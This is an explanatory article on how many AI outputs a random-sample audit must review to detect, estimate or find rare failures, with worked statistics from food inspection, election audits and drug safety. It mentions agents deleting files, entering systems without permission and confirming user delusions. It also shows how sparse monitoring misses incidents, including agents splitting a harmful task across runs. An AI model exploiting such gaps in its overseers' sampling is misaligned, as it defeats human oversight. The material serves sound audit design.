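# Sampling for rare failures: how many outputs an audit must review, and what it misses

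## What a partial audit can be asked to find

Companies that run AI systems usually log their outputs, including replies to users, calls to software tools, and whole runs in which an AI agent works on a task alone. Auditors search these logs for failures, such as a reply that confirms a user's delusion or a run in which an agent enters a computer without permission. When a log is too long to read in full, they read a random sample and infer what the rest contains. This works well for common failures, but how well it works for rare ones depends heavily on what the auditors want to know.

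Suppose a log contains 1,000,000 outputs, each a single item such as a reply. A hundred of them are incidents, meaning they contain the failure the audit is meant to find. The event rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that are incidents, here one in ten thousand. A reviewer reads 1,000 outputs drawn at random. Assume for now that she recognises every incident she reads.

She will probably find nothing. Her sample contains on average 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 incidents. Out of a thousand audits like hers, about 905 would find no incidents, about 90 would find exactly one, and about 5 would find more than one. The 90% chance of finding none is 0.9999, the chance that one output is harmless, raised to the power of 1,000. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US Department of Agriculture's meat and poultry inspectors, applies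 the same rule to violations in food samples.

The most likely result of auditing this log is therefore a clean report, even though the log contains a hundred incidents. The reviewer made no mistake and the sample was fair, but it was too small for incidents this rare.

### Random samples, coverage and the unit of review

A sack holds a million grains of rice, a hundred of them black. A scoop of a thousand grains is a random sample if someone has shaken the sack well first. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual by the audit agency of the US Congress, defines a random sample more strictly: every item has a known chance of selection, and selecting one item does not affect the selection of any other. The manual contrasts this with taking the nearest items, such as the poison gas shells closest to the bunker door. An auditor does much the same when she reads the most recent thousand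 of a million AI replies, or a thousand that users complained about. She may well find more incidents that way, but she can't generalize from her thousand to the other 999,000.

Coverage, written *f*, is the share of all outputs that the audit reviews. Here it is 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. If the outputs are chosen at random, *f* is also the chance that any particular incident is in the sample.

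Independence can refer to the way the auditor draws outputs or to the way failures arise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal to check whether people still understand the research their organisation produces with AI, assumes both: auditors select contributions at random, and one contribution's failure has no bearing on another's. Under those assumptions, and with a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. By the same formula, a sample of 17 outputs from the million-output log would contain an incident only about once in 600 tries, because the event rate is so much lower.

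Failures often occur in clusters. One user with a trick that works may account for fifty of a hundred incidents. Clustering doesn't harm an audit that draws single outputs at random from the whole log, because only the total number of failures matters there. It matters a good deal if the auditor takes one afternoon's outputs as a block.

Then there is the unit of review, the thing that the auditor draws and reads as one item. It can be a message, a tool call, a conversation or an agent run, and an event rate means little until somebody names the unit. OpenAI has published a pair of figures that show how much can hang on it. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.01% of messages to its chatbot indicate possible signs of psychosis or mania, exactly one in ten thousand. Counted by users active in a given week, the figure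 is 0.07%, seven times as high. (These are signs in what users write. They are not failures of the model, though they mark the conversations where a failure would do most damage.)

The gap can be wider for agents. If each tool call has an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of being an incident, a run of 100 calls has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. A run is therefore about a hundred times more likely than a single call to contain an incident, but an auditor who samples runs has a hundred times as much to read per item and can more easily overlook a bad call in the middle of a long run. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, discuss the same choice of unit in animal disease, where the unit may be an animal, a herd or a village. They note that one sick child in a family of three is easier to notice than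 one sick salmon in a cage of 20,000.

### Why one in ten thousand matters

If one in ten thousand outputs fails, a service that produces 10 million outputs a day will have 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year. How serious that is depends on the type of failure. A thousand clumsy sentences a day would hardly matter, but a thousand agents deleting files they should have left alone would be an emergency.

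Rates of this order occur in real traffic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form was "reality distortion potential", where the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The severe forms for value judgments and actions were rarer, and all three rates fell between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume the researchers assume for illustration, 0.076% is about 76,000 conversations.

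A reader who drew 1,000 of those conversations at random would expect to find 0.76 cases of severe reality distortion potential. She would have nearly an even chance of finding none, and could then finish the review believing that the problem was hypothetical.

Volume also changes which probabilities count as negligible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain, and it considers probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. At 10 million outputs a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would occur about once every hundred days, and a one-in-a-hundred-thousand failure about a hundred times a day.

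### Four questions that one audit cannot answer equally well

Someone who orders an audit may want to know whether the failure exists, how common it is, which outputs contain it, or how soon anyone will notice it. A sample large enough to answer one of these questions can be nearly useless for another. People who monitor animal disease have long treated them separately. Cameron and colleagues write that surveillance can serve to show that a disease is absent, estimate how common it is, find cases to act on, or detect a new disease early. They judge an estimate of how common a disease is by its precision and freedom from bias. They judge a claim of absence partly by the chance that the surveillance would have caught at least one case if the disease had been present at a given level. They propose their own measure for early detection.

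Showing that a kind of failure exists usually takes the least reading, because the auditor can stop after finding one incident. Financial auditors use discovery sampling for this, which GAO describes as sampling with a specified probability of including at least one item of a very rare kind, such as a fraudulent payment. As usually applied, it doesn't estimate how common the fraud is.

Finding one failure in a sample proves that the failure occurs, but not that it is common. GAO's manual goes too far in telling auditors to set an intolerable error rate, draw a sample of matching size and, if they find an error, conclude that the true rate is at least as high as the intolerable one. Suppose an auditor of the million-output log decides that 1% would be intolerable and reads 300 outputs. She has about a 3% chance of finding one of the hundred incidents, and if she does, the true rate is still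 only a hundredth of her limit. Finding no failures proves less than finding one, because it makes high rates implausible but doesn't rule out low ones.

Estimating how common the failure is requires reviewing more outputs. In a sample of 1,000, the observed rate can only be a multiple of 0.1%, so it cannot match the example's true rate of 0.01%. A reviewer who divides the number of failures found by 1,000 will estimate 0 after finding none, which is too low, and 0.1% after finding one, which is ten times too high.

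The same problem arises in research on rare failures of fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand rollouts per model (a rollout is one complete attempt at a task) typically produce no failures, which is not enough to establish a failure rate. The researchers wanted to know whether extra training on secure examples had made failures rarer, but they could not tell from samples in which neither model failed. They estimated that measuring both rates well enough to compare them would take a few hundred thousand rollouts in total by direct sampling. Sharma and colleagues could give a narrow range for a rate close to the one in the example because they had 1.5 million conversations: they found signs that a user had actually taken a distorted action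 in 0.018% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016% to 0.021%.

An audit may also be asked which outputs contain the failure, and this is what matters to the people affected. Somebody may have to warn the users who received dangerous advice, or repair the files that an agent damaged. To do that, the auditors need to find the specific incidents, and knowing the rate doesn't help. Even the one reviewer in ten who finds something has most likely found one incident and missed the other 99. An audit's capture share, the share of all incidents that it finds, on average equals its coverage, which here is 0.1%.

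GAO's manual calls it incorrect that a larger population needs a larger sample, or that a sample must always be a certain percentage of the population. For estimating a rate, the manual is right or close to it, because the size of the log hardly matters until the sample exceeds about 5% of it. If the log were ten times longer, with 10 million outputs and 1,000 incidents, a sample of 1,000 would still have the same 90% chance of containing no incidents. But the number of unread incidents would grow from about 100 to about 1,000. An audit's ability to detect a failure and estimate its rate depends mainly on how many outputs are reviewed, but the share of incidents it finds depends on the fraction reviewed, so the audit must grow with the service to keep finding the same share.

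Estimating how soon anyone will notice a failure requires knowing how quickly outputs are produced and reviewed. Suppose the million outputs are one day's traffic, and the reviewer reads a fresh random 1,000 every day. She would find an incident about once every ten days, and about a thousand incidents would go out in that time. If a faulty update caused the failure, it would have been live throughout those ten days.

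Cameron and colleagues express the probability of early detection as the product of population coverage, temporal coverage and the chance that an examination recognises the disease. For a random sample, population coverage is the sample size divided by the population. Temporal coverage is the chance that the examination happens within the target time. In their example, a test every four weeks and a target of seven days give a temporal coverage of 25%. By the same calculation, a reviewer who covers 0.1% of an AI system's outputs, reads only every fourth week and wants to detect the first incident within seven days would succeed with a probability of 0.1% × 25%, or one in four thousand, even if she never misjudged an output. Surveillance that misses the first case may still detect the outbreak, since the chance of detecting at least one case rises quickly as cases multiply, but Cameron and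 colleagues add that by then it may be too late to control the disease cheaply.

### Reading a log and testing a model

The audits described so far sample outputs that already exist. Before a release there is no log of real use, so developers test a model by giving it queries and reading the outputs. The arithmetic is the same as for a small sample from a log, so a test of 1,000 new outputs has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten thousand. But the two results describe different things.

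A log contains a fixed number of incidents, and a team with enough time could count them exactly by reading all of it, which statisticians call a census. A model has no finite list of outputs to read, and the same query can produce a refusal many times and then useful instructions for something dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an output sampled in response to it shows the behaviour in question. They found that many queries have elicitation probabilities above zero but under 1%, so a harmless output in the log is weak evidence that the query behind it was safe.

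Even a complete reading of the log leaves some doubt about the model. If a census finds exactly 100 incidents in a million outputs, another million outputs from the same model under the same kind of use would typically contain between 80 and 120. The use may also change. GAO's manual gives the example of an estimate of the average weight of the agency's male employees, based on a staff list a year out of date. However precise it is, that estimate describes last year's staff, just as a log from before a model update describes the earlier model.

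Testers must also choose which queries to use, whereas a log already contains the queries users sent. OpenAI separates its estimates for real traffic from its "offline evaluations", structured tests before deployment that use examples chosen because they are likely to draw out bad responses. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, automated grading scored a new version of the company's GPT-5 model as 92% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic, so the remaining 8% is not the rate of such failures in ChatGPT. Hard cases are useful for discovering a failure and seeing whether a new version handles it better, but they do not directly measure how often it will happen to ordinary users.

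Jones and colleagues observe that a test can miss failures even when its queries come from the same distribution as those of real users, because evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 outputs can pass a 1,000-query test with no failures, then produce about 1,000 failures on its first day in service if it generates 10 million outputs a day.

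Only two of the four questions, existence and frequency, apply unchanged to such a test. Nobody has to trace the failed outputs, because no user received them, although developers will want to know which kinds of query caused them. Absence is harder to establish. If reviewers read a whole log without missing anything and find no incidents, they can say it contains none. They can't say the same about a model, however many clean test outputs they review, because more clean outputs only lower the upper bound on how often it fails.

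## How large a random sample must be to find one incident

If incidents occur in one of every ten thousand outputs, a reviewer must read tens of thousands to have a good chance of finding even one.

### The detection formula

An output drawn at random is an incident with probability p and harmless with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, two outputs are both harmless with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), three with probability (1 − p)^3, and n with probability (1 − p)^n. Either all n outputs are harmless or the sample contains at least one incident, so the detection probability is

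1 − (1 − p)^n.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident she reads. It also assumes that the log is much longer than the sample, so that removing one output hardly changes the incident rate among the rest.

For small p there is a simpler form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and at p = 0.0001 the second term is 20,000 times smaller than the first. Without the small terms, the logarithm of (1 − p)^n is −np, and the detection probability becomes

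1 − e^(−np),

where e is about 2.718. Statisticians call this the Poisson form, after the distribution that describes counts of rare, independent events. At 10,000 outputs the two formulas differ by less than 0.002 percentage points.

A sample contains np incidents on average, and in the Poisson form the chance of finding at least one depends only on that product. If the incident rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains one incident on average, but some samples contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

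To find the sample size for a chosen detection probability c, set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − c and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), or about −ln(1 − c) / p.

At an event rate of one in ten thousand, the formulas give these values:

| Outputs read | Incidents in the sample, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
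| 6,932 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 23,025 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 29,956 | 3 | 95% |
| 46,050 | 4.6 | 99% |

When a sample is small, reviewing ten times as many outputs makes finding an incident nearly ten times as likely. As the sample grows, each additional output raises the chance by less. Raising it from 95% to 99% takes another 16,000 outputs, more than twice the number needed to reach 50%.

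The FSIS table for food inspectors covers violation rates from 10% down to 0.1%. For a rate of 0.1%, it lists sample sizes of 2,302, 2,995 and 4,603 for detection probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%. A failure rate of one in ten thousand is a tenth of that, and the sample sizes in the table above are ten times as large, to within 20 outputs. FSIS also highlights a sample of 800, which has a 99.97% chance of detecting a 1% violation rate. A sample of 800 outputs from an AI system that fails once in ten thousand would have a 7.7% chance of including a failure.

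An auditor who only wants to know whether the failure exists can stop reading at the first incident. If she plans to review 29,956 outputs and the true rate is one in ten thousand, she will read about 9,500 on average. If the true rate is one in a thousand, she will read about 1,000 on average. If the log is clean, she will have to read all 29,956.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditor has read n randomly sampled outputs and found no incidents. If incidents occur at rate p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. By a common convention, she rules out a rate at 95% confidence if this probability is less than 5%. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the borderline rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

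After 1,000 clean outputs, the auditor can rule out rates above about 0.3%. That is thirty times the rate she is looking for, so the log could still have one incident in ten thousand outputs, or even one in a thousand. To rule out a rate of one in ten thousand, she needs about 30,000 clean outputs. The same number gives a 95% chance of detecting an incident at that rate, because both figures come from the same equation. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, an article on medical evidence, gives the requirement for a side effect of that frequency as 30,000 to 50,000 patients without an event, for 95% to 99% confidence.

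The rule of three is a standard warning in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. They recommend it for series of more than 30 patients. The exact 95% upper bound for a sample with no incidents is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is always slightly lower than the rule's 3/n. For ten patients the exact figure is 26% and the rule gives 30%; for 1,000 outputs they are 0.299% and 0.3%. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favors a general formula over the rule because the designers of a small pilot study may not want to work at 95%.

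The exact method also works when the sample contains incidents. With k incidents in the sample, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time. If an audit finds one incident in 1,000 outputs, the estimated rate is 0.1% and the upper bound is 0.47%. The lower bound, the rate at which one or more incidents would turn up only 5% of the time, is about 0.005%, or one in 19,500. The auditor therefore cannot distinguish a rate of one in 19,500 from one about ninety times higher.

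The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety methods, warns that regulatory guidance can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. When a side effect comes to light only after a drug is on sale, the guidance uses the rule to assign it a frequency from the trials in which nobody had it. If 300 trial patients did not have the reaction, the limit is 1 in 100, even if the reaction occurs in one person in a million. A company that found no incidents in 1,000 outputs and multiplied the 0.3% limit by 10 million outputs a day would estimate 30,000 incidents a day, even if the true rate were one in 10,000 and the actual number 1,000.

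*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine probabilities, as they do when they add or average several limits. If a company has ten products with equal traffic, and its auditors read 1,000 outputs from each and find no incidents, the limit for each product is 0.3%, and so is the average of the ten limits. But the auditors have read 10,000 clean outputs in all, so the limit for the company's traffic as a whole is 0.03%. The ten products cannot plausibly all be at their limits, because the 10,000 outputs would then have contained about thirty incidents.

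### What to believe after a clean sample

The 95% in the rule of three describes how reliable the method is over many audits, not the probability that this particular system's true rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the auditor needs a starting opinion about the rate, called a prior, and updates it with the audit results using Bayes' rule.

Suppose an auditor thinks a failure either never happens or happens once in ten thousand outputs, and gives the two possibilities even odds. She reads 1,000 outputs and finds no failures. This result was certain if the failure never happens, and had a probability of 90.5% if it happens once in ten thousand outputs. Her probability that it happens once in ten thousand should therefore fall only from 50% to 0.905 / (1 + 0.905), or 47.5%. With 10,000 clean outputs it falls to 27%, and with 29,956 to just under 5%.

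The answer depends on how sure she was before sampling. If she had been 99% sure that the failure occurs at this rate, perhaps because earlier versions of the system had it, she would still be 83% sure after reviewing 29,956 clean outputs. Yet the classical method would let her report from the same sample that she had ruled out this rate at 95% confidence.

Real opinions cover a range of rates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, represent them with beta distributions, a family of curves with two settings, *a* and *b*. Beta(*a*, *b*) carries as much information as seeing *a* incidents in *a* + *b* outputs, and after *n* clean outputs it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out often choose a "noninformative" prior, such as Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely,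 or Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near the two ends. The choice matters when an audit finds no incidents, though in most problems it hardly does. After 1,000 clean outputs, the auditor can be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.30% with the first prior, or 0.19% with the second. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors are not really noninformative when the count is zero. They also find them unrealistic, because both give even odds that the rate is above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe of a rare side effect.

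They prefer to use what people already know. In one of their examples, a dye that radiologists inject before a scan has long caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. With a prior centred on the old dye's record, the 95% limit is 0.11%. For an AI audit, a prior of Beta(1, 9,999) would mean a best guess of one failure in 10,000 outputs. Reviewing 1,000 clean outputs would lower that guess only to one in 11,000, so the auditor would have learned little.

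The weakness of this approach is that the prior alone can change the limit from 1.8% to 0.11% for the same 167 patients. A developer that starts by assuming its model is safe can get a reassuring limit after reading very few outputs. An outside reader can correct for that if the developer also publishes how many outputs it read and how many incidents it found.

A high limit on the false-alarm rate is not always the cautious choice, because it can make a real problem look less likely. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this when the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the doctors had put the rule-of-three limit on false positives, 3 in 13,000, into Bayes' rule, they would have put the chance that she had the disorder at under 2%. With Winkler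 and colleagues' best estimate of the false-positive rate, one in 14,000, the chance is about 5%. An auditor who used the highest plausible false-alarm rate for an automatic check would likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm was genuine.

### When the log is short

The formulas so far apply to a reviewer who puts each output back before drawing the next. In practice she reads each output once. Each harmless output she sets aside slightly raises the share of incidents among the rest, so she needs a smaller sample than the table lists. The reduction is negligible in a long log and large in a short one.

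Suppose a log contains N outputs, K of them incidents, and an audit draws n outputs at random. The first draw is harmless with probability (N − K)/N, the second with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) if the first was harmless, and so on. The product of these n fractions is the chance of finding no incidents, which is a hypergeometric probability. It is tedious to compute by hand, but we can get the same number by considering each incident in turn instead of each draw. With coverage f = n/N, the sample misses the first incident with probability 1 − f. If the log is much larger than K, it misses each of the others with nearly the same probability, so the chance of missing all K is about (1 − f)^K.

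With one incident in the log, the chance of finding it equals the coverage. If the log has 10,000 outputs, a reviewer must read 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding the incident. The formula for long logs gives 29,956, about three times the size of the log. With 10 incidents in 100,000 outputs, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f)^10, where f is the coverage. This falls to 0.05 at a coverage of 25.9%.

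The event rate is one in ten thousand in every row of this table:

| Outputs in the log | Incidents | Outputs to read for 95% detection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 25,900 | 25.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 29,500 | 3.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | about 29,900 | 0.3% |

Industrial statisticians drew up tables for sampling batches of goods in the 1930s, and financial auditors have similar tables for sampling records. Election officials face the same problem when they recount the paper ballots of some precincts to check the electronic totals. In *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, Rivest (2006) wanted a formula that officials could use with a pocket calculator. He started from the rule-of-three sample of 3N/K items, drawn with replacement, and worked out that it would contain about N × (1 − e^(−3/K)) different items. He proposed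 drawing that many without replacement. For 400 precincts (N), 10 of them corrupted (K), the rule of three gives 120 recounts. About 16 of those draws would be repeats, so the corrected rule gives 104. The true minimum, found by computer search, is 103.

Rivest had no proof that the correction was always accurate. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007), in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, supplied a formula that has one:

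n = (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/K)), rounded up.

They proved that the formula never gives too small a sample, and that for confidence levels up to 99.75% the sample is never more than 3 too large. For 10 incidents in 100,000 outputs, the formula gives 25,886. It also agrees with older tables. For 5 errors in 500 records, both the formula and a 1966 US Air Force table reprinted by GAO give a sample of 225 for 95% confidence.

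All these formulas need a value for K, the number of incidents that the audit must not miss. Election officials can derive it from the harm they want to prevent. Aslam and colleagues follow earlier work in assuming that a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Each vote moved from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so a corrupted precinct can shift the margin by at most 40% of its votes. To overturn a 1% margin, the cheat must therefore corrupt at least 2.5% of the precincts, or 10 out of 400. Auditors can ignore any smaller fraud, since it would not have changed the winner. AI audits seldom have such a natural threshold, so someone has to decide how many incidents would be intolerable. That number will depend on the type of incident, such as a clumsy sentence or a deleted file.

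Some election laws set a flat percentage instead; California's, for example, required officials to audit 1%. Aslam and colleagues consider this unjustified, because by the rule of three a 1% sample has a 95% chance of finding a bad item only if there are at least 300 of them. At one incident in ten thousand outputs, a log must have 3 million outputs to contain 300 incidents. Reviewing 1% of a log of 100,000 would find an incident about 10% of the time, and reviewing 1% of a million about 63% of the time. For a log of 10 million, 1% is more than three times the sample needed for a 95% chance. A company that reviews the same percentage of every product's outputs is therefore most likely to miss failures this rare in the products with the fewest outputs.

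### Measuring a rate takes far more reading than detecting it

An auditor who reads 29,956 outputs has a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs once in ten thousand outputs, but the sample is too small to estimate the failure's rate reliably. She will find three incidents on average, but 15% of the time she will find exactly one, and 8% of the time six or more. If she divides the count by the sample size, her estimate will be a third of the true rate in the first case and at least twice the true rate in the second.

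A count of rare, independent events typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. If a sample is expected to contain 100 incidents, the actual count will usually be between about 90 and 110, and the standard error of the estimated rate is about 10% of the rate. If one output in ten thousand is an incident, an auditor must review 1,000,000 outputs to expect 100 incidents. Halving the error takes four times as many outputs.

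Self-driving cars pose the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show how safe they are. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of autonomous cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. But the cars will sometimes kill people, and testers would then want to know how often. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, they would need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that a 95% interval covers. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, 32 times the distance needed for the first test. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour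 would need 12.5 years for the first test and about 400 for the second.

The ratio of 32 is 96 incidents divided by 3, so it also applies to AI outputs. An audit must review about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs once in ten thousand outputs, and about 960,000 to estimate the failure's rate to within 20%.

When they plan a study, drug researchers distinguish between finding one adverse reaction and estimating the rate. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* is the protocol for a study of a drug that controls bleeding. It starts from an earlier survey that found adverse reactions in 0.079% of 10,094 patients, or about eight people. At that rate, by the rule of three, 3,800 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction. The researchers plan to enrol 20,000, partly because they want a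 more precise rate. They can still expect only about 16 reactions, so the standard error would be 25% of the estimated rate.

An auditor who cares only about one finished log can review fewer outputs. If she reads a random half of the million-output log from the earlier example, she will find about 50 of its 100 incidents, and she can double her count to estimate the total. This estimate has a standard error of 10%, which comes entirely from the half she has not read. She can therefore measure the number of incidents in this log from 500,000 outputs as precisely as she could measure the model's incident rate from 1,000,000.

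Often the auditor wants to know whether a rate has changed. Suppose a failure has long occurred once in ten thousand outputs, and she wants to find out whether an update has doubled it to two in ten thousand. She is willing to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and she wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. A convenient approximation uses the fact that the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever its average. The square roots of the two expected counts must then lie far enough apart to allow for both kinds of error:

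√(0.0002 × n) − √(0.0001 × n) = (1.645 + 0.842) / 2.

Here 1.645 is the number of standard deviations for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, and 0.842 is the number for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The solution is about 90,000 outputs.

Exact Poisson probabilities nearly confirm this. In 90,000 outputs the auditor expects 9 incidents at the old rate and 18 at the doubled one. If she raises the alarm at 15 or more incidents, she will raise it about 4% of the time when nothing has changed and 79% of the time when the rate has doubled. To reach 80% she needs about 91,000 outputs. Raising the alarm at 14 would catch more real doublings, but the false alarm rate at 90,000 outputs would rise to 7%.

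The calculation assumes that the auditor already knows the old rate. Kalra and Paddock make the same assumption about human drivers, and note that it gives a best-case estimate of the miles needed. The assumption introduces little error in their case, because the statistics on American roads cover nearly 3 trillion miles a year. An AI developer may have no such record. If the auditor has to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, then by the square-root approximation they need about 180,000 outputs from before the update and about 180,000 from after it. A reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs a day would need almost a year to read all 360,000.

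## Why finding one incident is not finding most of them

An auditor who reads a random 3% of the million-output log, or 30,000 outputs, has a 95% chance of finding at least one of its hundred incidents. On average, she finds three and misses the other 97. Someone who hears only the 95% figure may think she found 95% of the incidents.

### Capture share equals coverage

If a log contains K incidents, a random sample with coverage f includes each one with probability f. Each incident therefore adds f to the average number found, so that average is K × f. Dividing by K gives an average capture share of f.

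An audit with 3% coverage finds 3% of the incidents on average, whether the log contains ten incidents or ten thousand. The event rate doesn't affect this share. The incidents don't need to be independent either, because averages add up even when failures come in groups.

Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 outputs a day, so her 30,000 took a month. Reading another 30,000 would raise her chance of finding at least one incident from 95.2% to 99.8%, which is hardly worth a second month if she only wants to know whether the failure exists. But the average number of incidents found would double from three to six, so the second month is as useful as the first if she has to warn every affected user.

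The actual number found varies around its average. When the log is much longer than the number of incidents, it closely follows the binomial distribution, in which the chance of finding exactly k of K incidents is

C(K, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(K − k),

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents from K. With 100 incidents and 3% coverage, fewer than one audit in a thousand finds ten or more, so luck will not make up for low coverage.

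An auditor who wants to be confident of finding a given share must read somewhat more than that share. If she reads half the log, she finds at least 50 of the 100 incidents only 54% of the time. The binomial formula gives the coverage she needs for a 95% chance of reaching each target:

| Incidents to find, out of 100 | Coverage needed | Outputs to read, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 3.0% | about 29,500 |
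| At least 10 | 15.2% | about 152,000 |
| At least 50 | 57.7% | about 577,000 |
| At least 90 | 93.7% | about 937,000 |
| All 100 | 99.95% | about 999,500 |

Finding half the incidents takes about twenty times as much reading as finding one. To be 95% sure of finding half, an auditor must read somewhat more than half the log, though the excess shrinks as incidents become more numerous. With 1,000 incidents, reading 52.6% is enough. If one output in ten thousand is an incident, being 95% sure of finding them all means leaving only about 500 outputs unread, even in a log of 10 million, because a larger remainder would be too likely to contain one.

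Inspectors in other fields accept this limit. In its food sampling guidelines, FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, warns that no sampling plan can ensure that every item in a lot conforms, and recommends sampling as a way to guarantee an acceptable quality level. Similarly, Aslam and colleagues say election officials would have to test everything to determine whether any fraud occurred at all.

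An auditor can still use a sample to estimate roughly how much it missed. In an example from *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, an auditor checks every twentieth item in an account of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Dividing by the 5% she checked, she projects a total of $60,000. She can correct the $3,000, but she doesn't know which of the other 950 items contain the remaining $57,000. An auditor who finds three incidents after reviewing 3% of a log can estimate that it contains about 100, although with so few found, the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 290.

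The US health programme Medicare estimates its payment errors from a sample of claims. For 2025 it put improper payments at 6.55% of the total, or $28.83 billion, according to HealthExec's *CMS releases ‘improper payment’ data, showing a small rise for Medicare Advantage*. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in an introduction to the review that its contractors recoup the overpayments reviewers find. This recovers money only on the claims reviewers read, while most of the estimated improper payments are on claims outside the sample.

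### A single incident

When a log contains only one incident, the chance of finding it equals the share of the log reviewed, so an audit that reviews 3% of the log will miss it 97% of the time.

Software engineers face this problem when they investigate a fault in a large computer system. They use traces, which are detailed records of what happened to a request as it passed from machine to machine. Recording every trace takes a lot of computing power and storage, so most systems trace only a few requests, chosen at random as they arrive. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, report that one widely used tool traces 0.1% of requests by default and that some companies trace as few as 0.001%. That is enough to study how a service usually behaves. But at the default rate, an unusual request that fails has only a 0.1% chance of having been traced, so a developer may know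 that an error occurred but have no trace to help find its cause.

The odds are far worse if explaining a failure requires several outputs. For example, a request may be slow because of others ahead of it in a queue, so the engineer needs traces of them all. If three requests matter and the system samples each independently at 0.1%, the chance of capturing all three is one in a billion. An auditor of AI agents would have the same problem if three agents each did one harmless-looking part of a harmful task and she sampled their runs independently.

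### How long the first find takes

Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs a day, including one incident on average, and a reviewer reads 100 of them at random. She has about a 1% chance each day of finding an incident, so her first find takes 100 days on average. Half of such reviewers would find one by day 69, but one in twenty would still have found nothing after about 300 days. If she has found nothing after 200 days and the failure is still there, she can still expect to wait another 100 days.

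The damage depends on how many incidents occur in that time. Each has a one in 100 chance of being in her sample, so on average 99 go unread before she finds the first. If a reviewer reads a fraction f of outputs, the average number of incidents up to and including the first find is 1/f, regardless of event rate or traffic. If traffic grew tenfold and she still read 1%, she would find the first incident after about ten days instead of 100, but she would still have missed about 99 others by then.

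The calculations so far assume a constant event rate, but a failure can also spread, for example when users share a trick that gets past a model's safeguards. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* handles a similar case, a new virus variant, by applying the detection formula to each day, with the variant's prevalence that day as the event rate. Multiplying the daily chances of missing the variant gives the chance that laboratories have still not found it.

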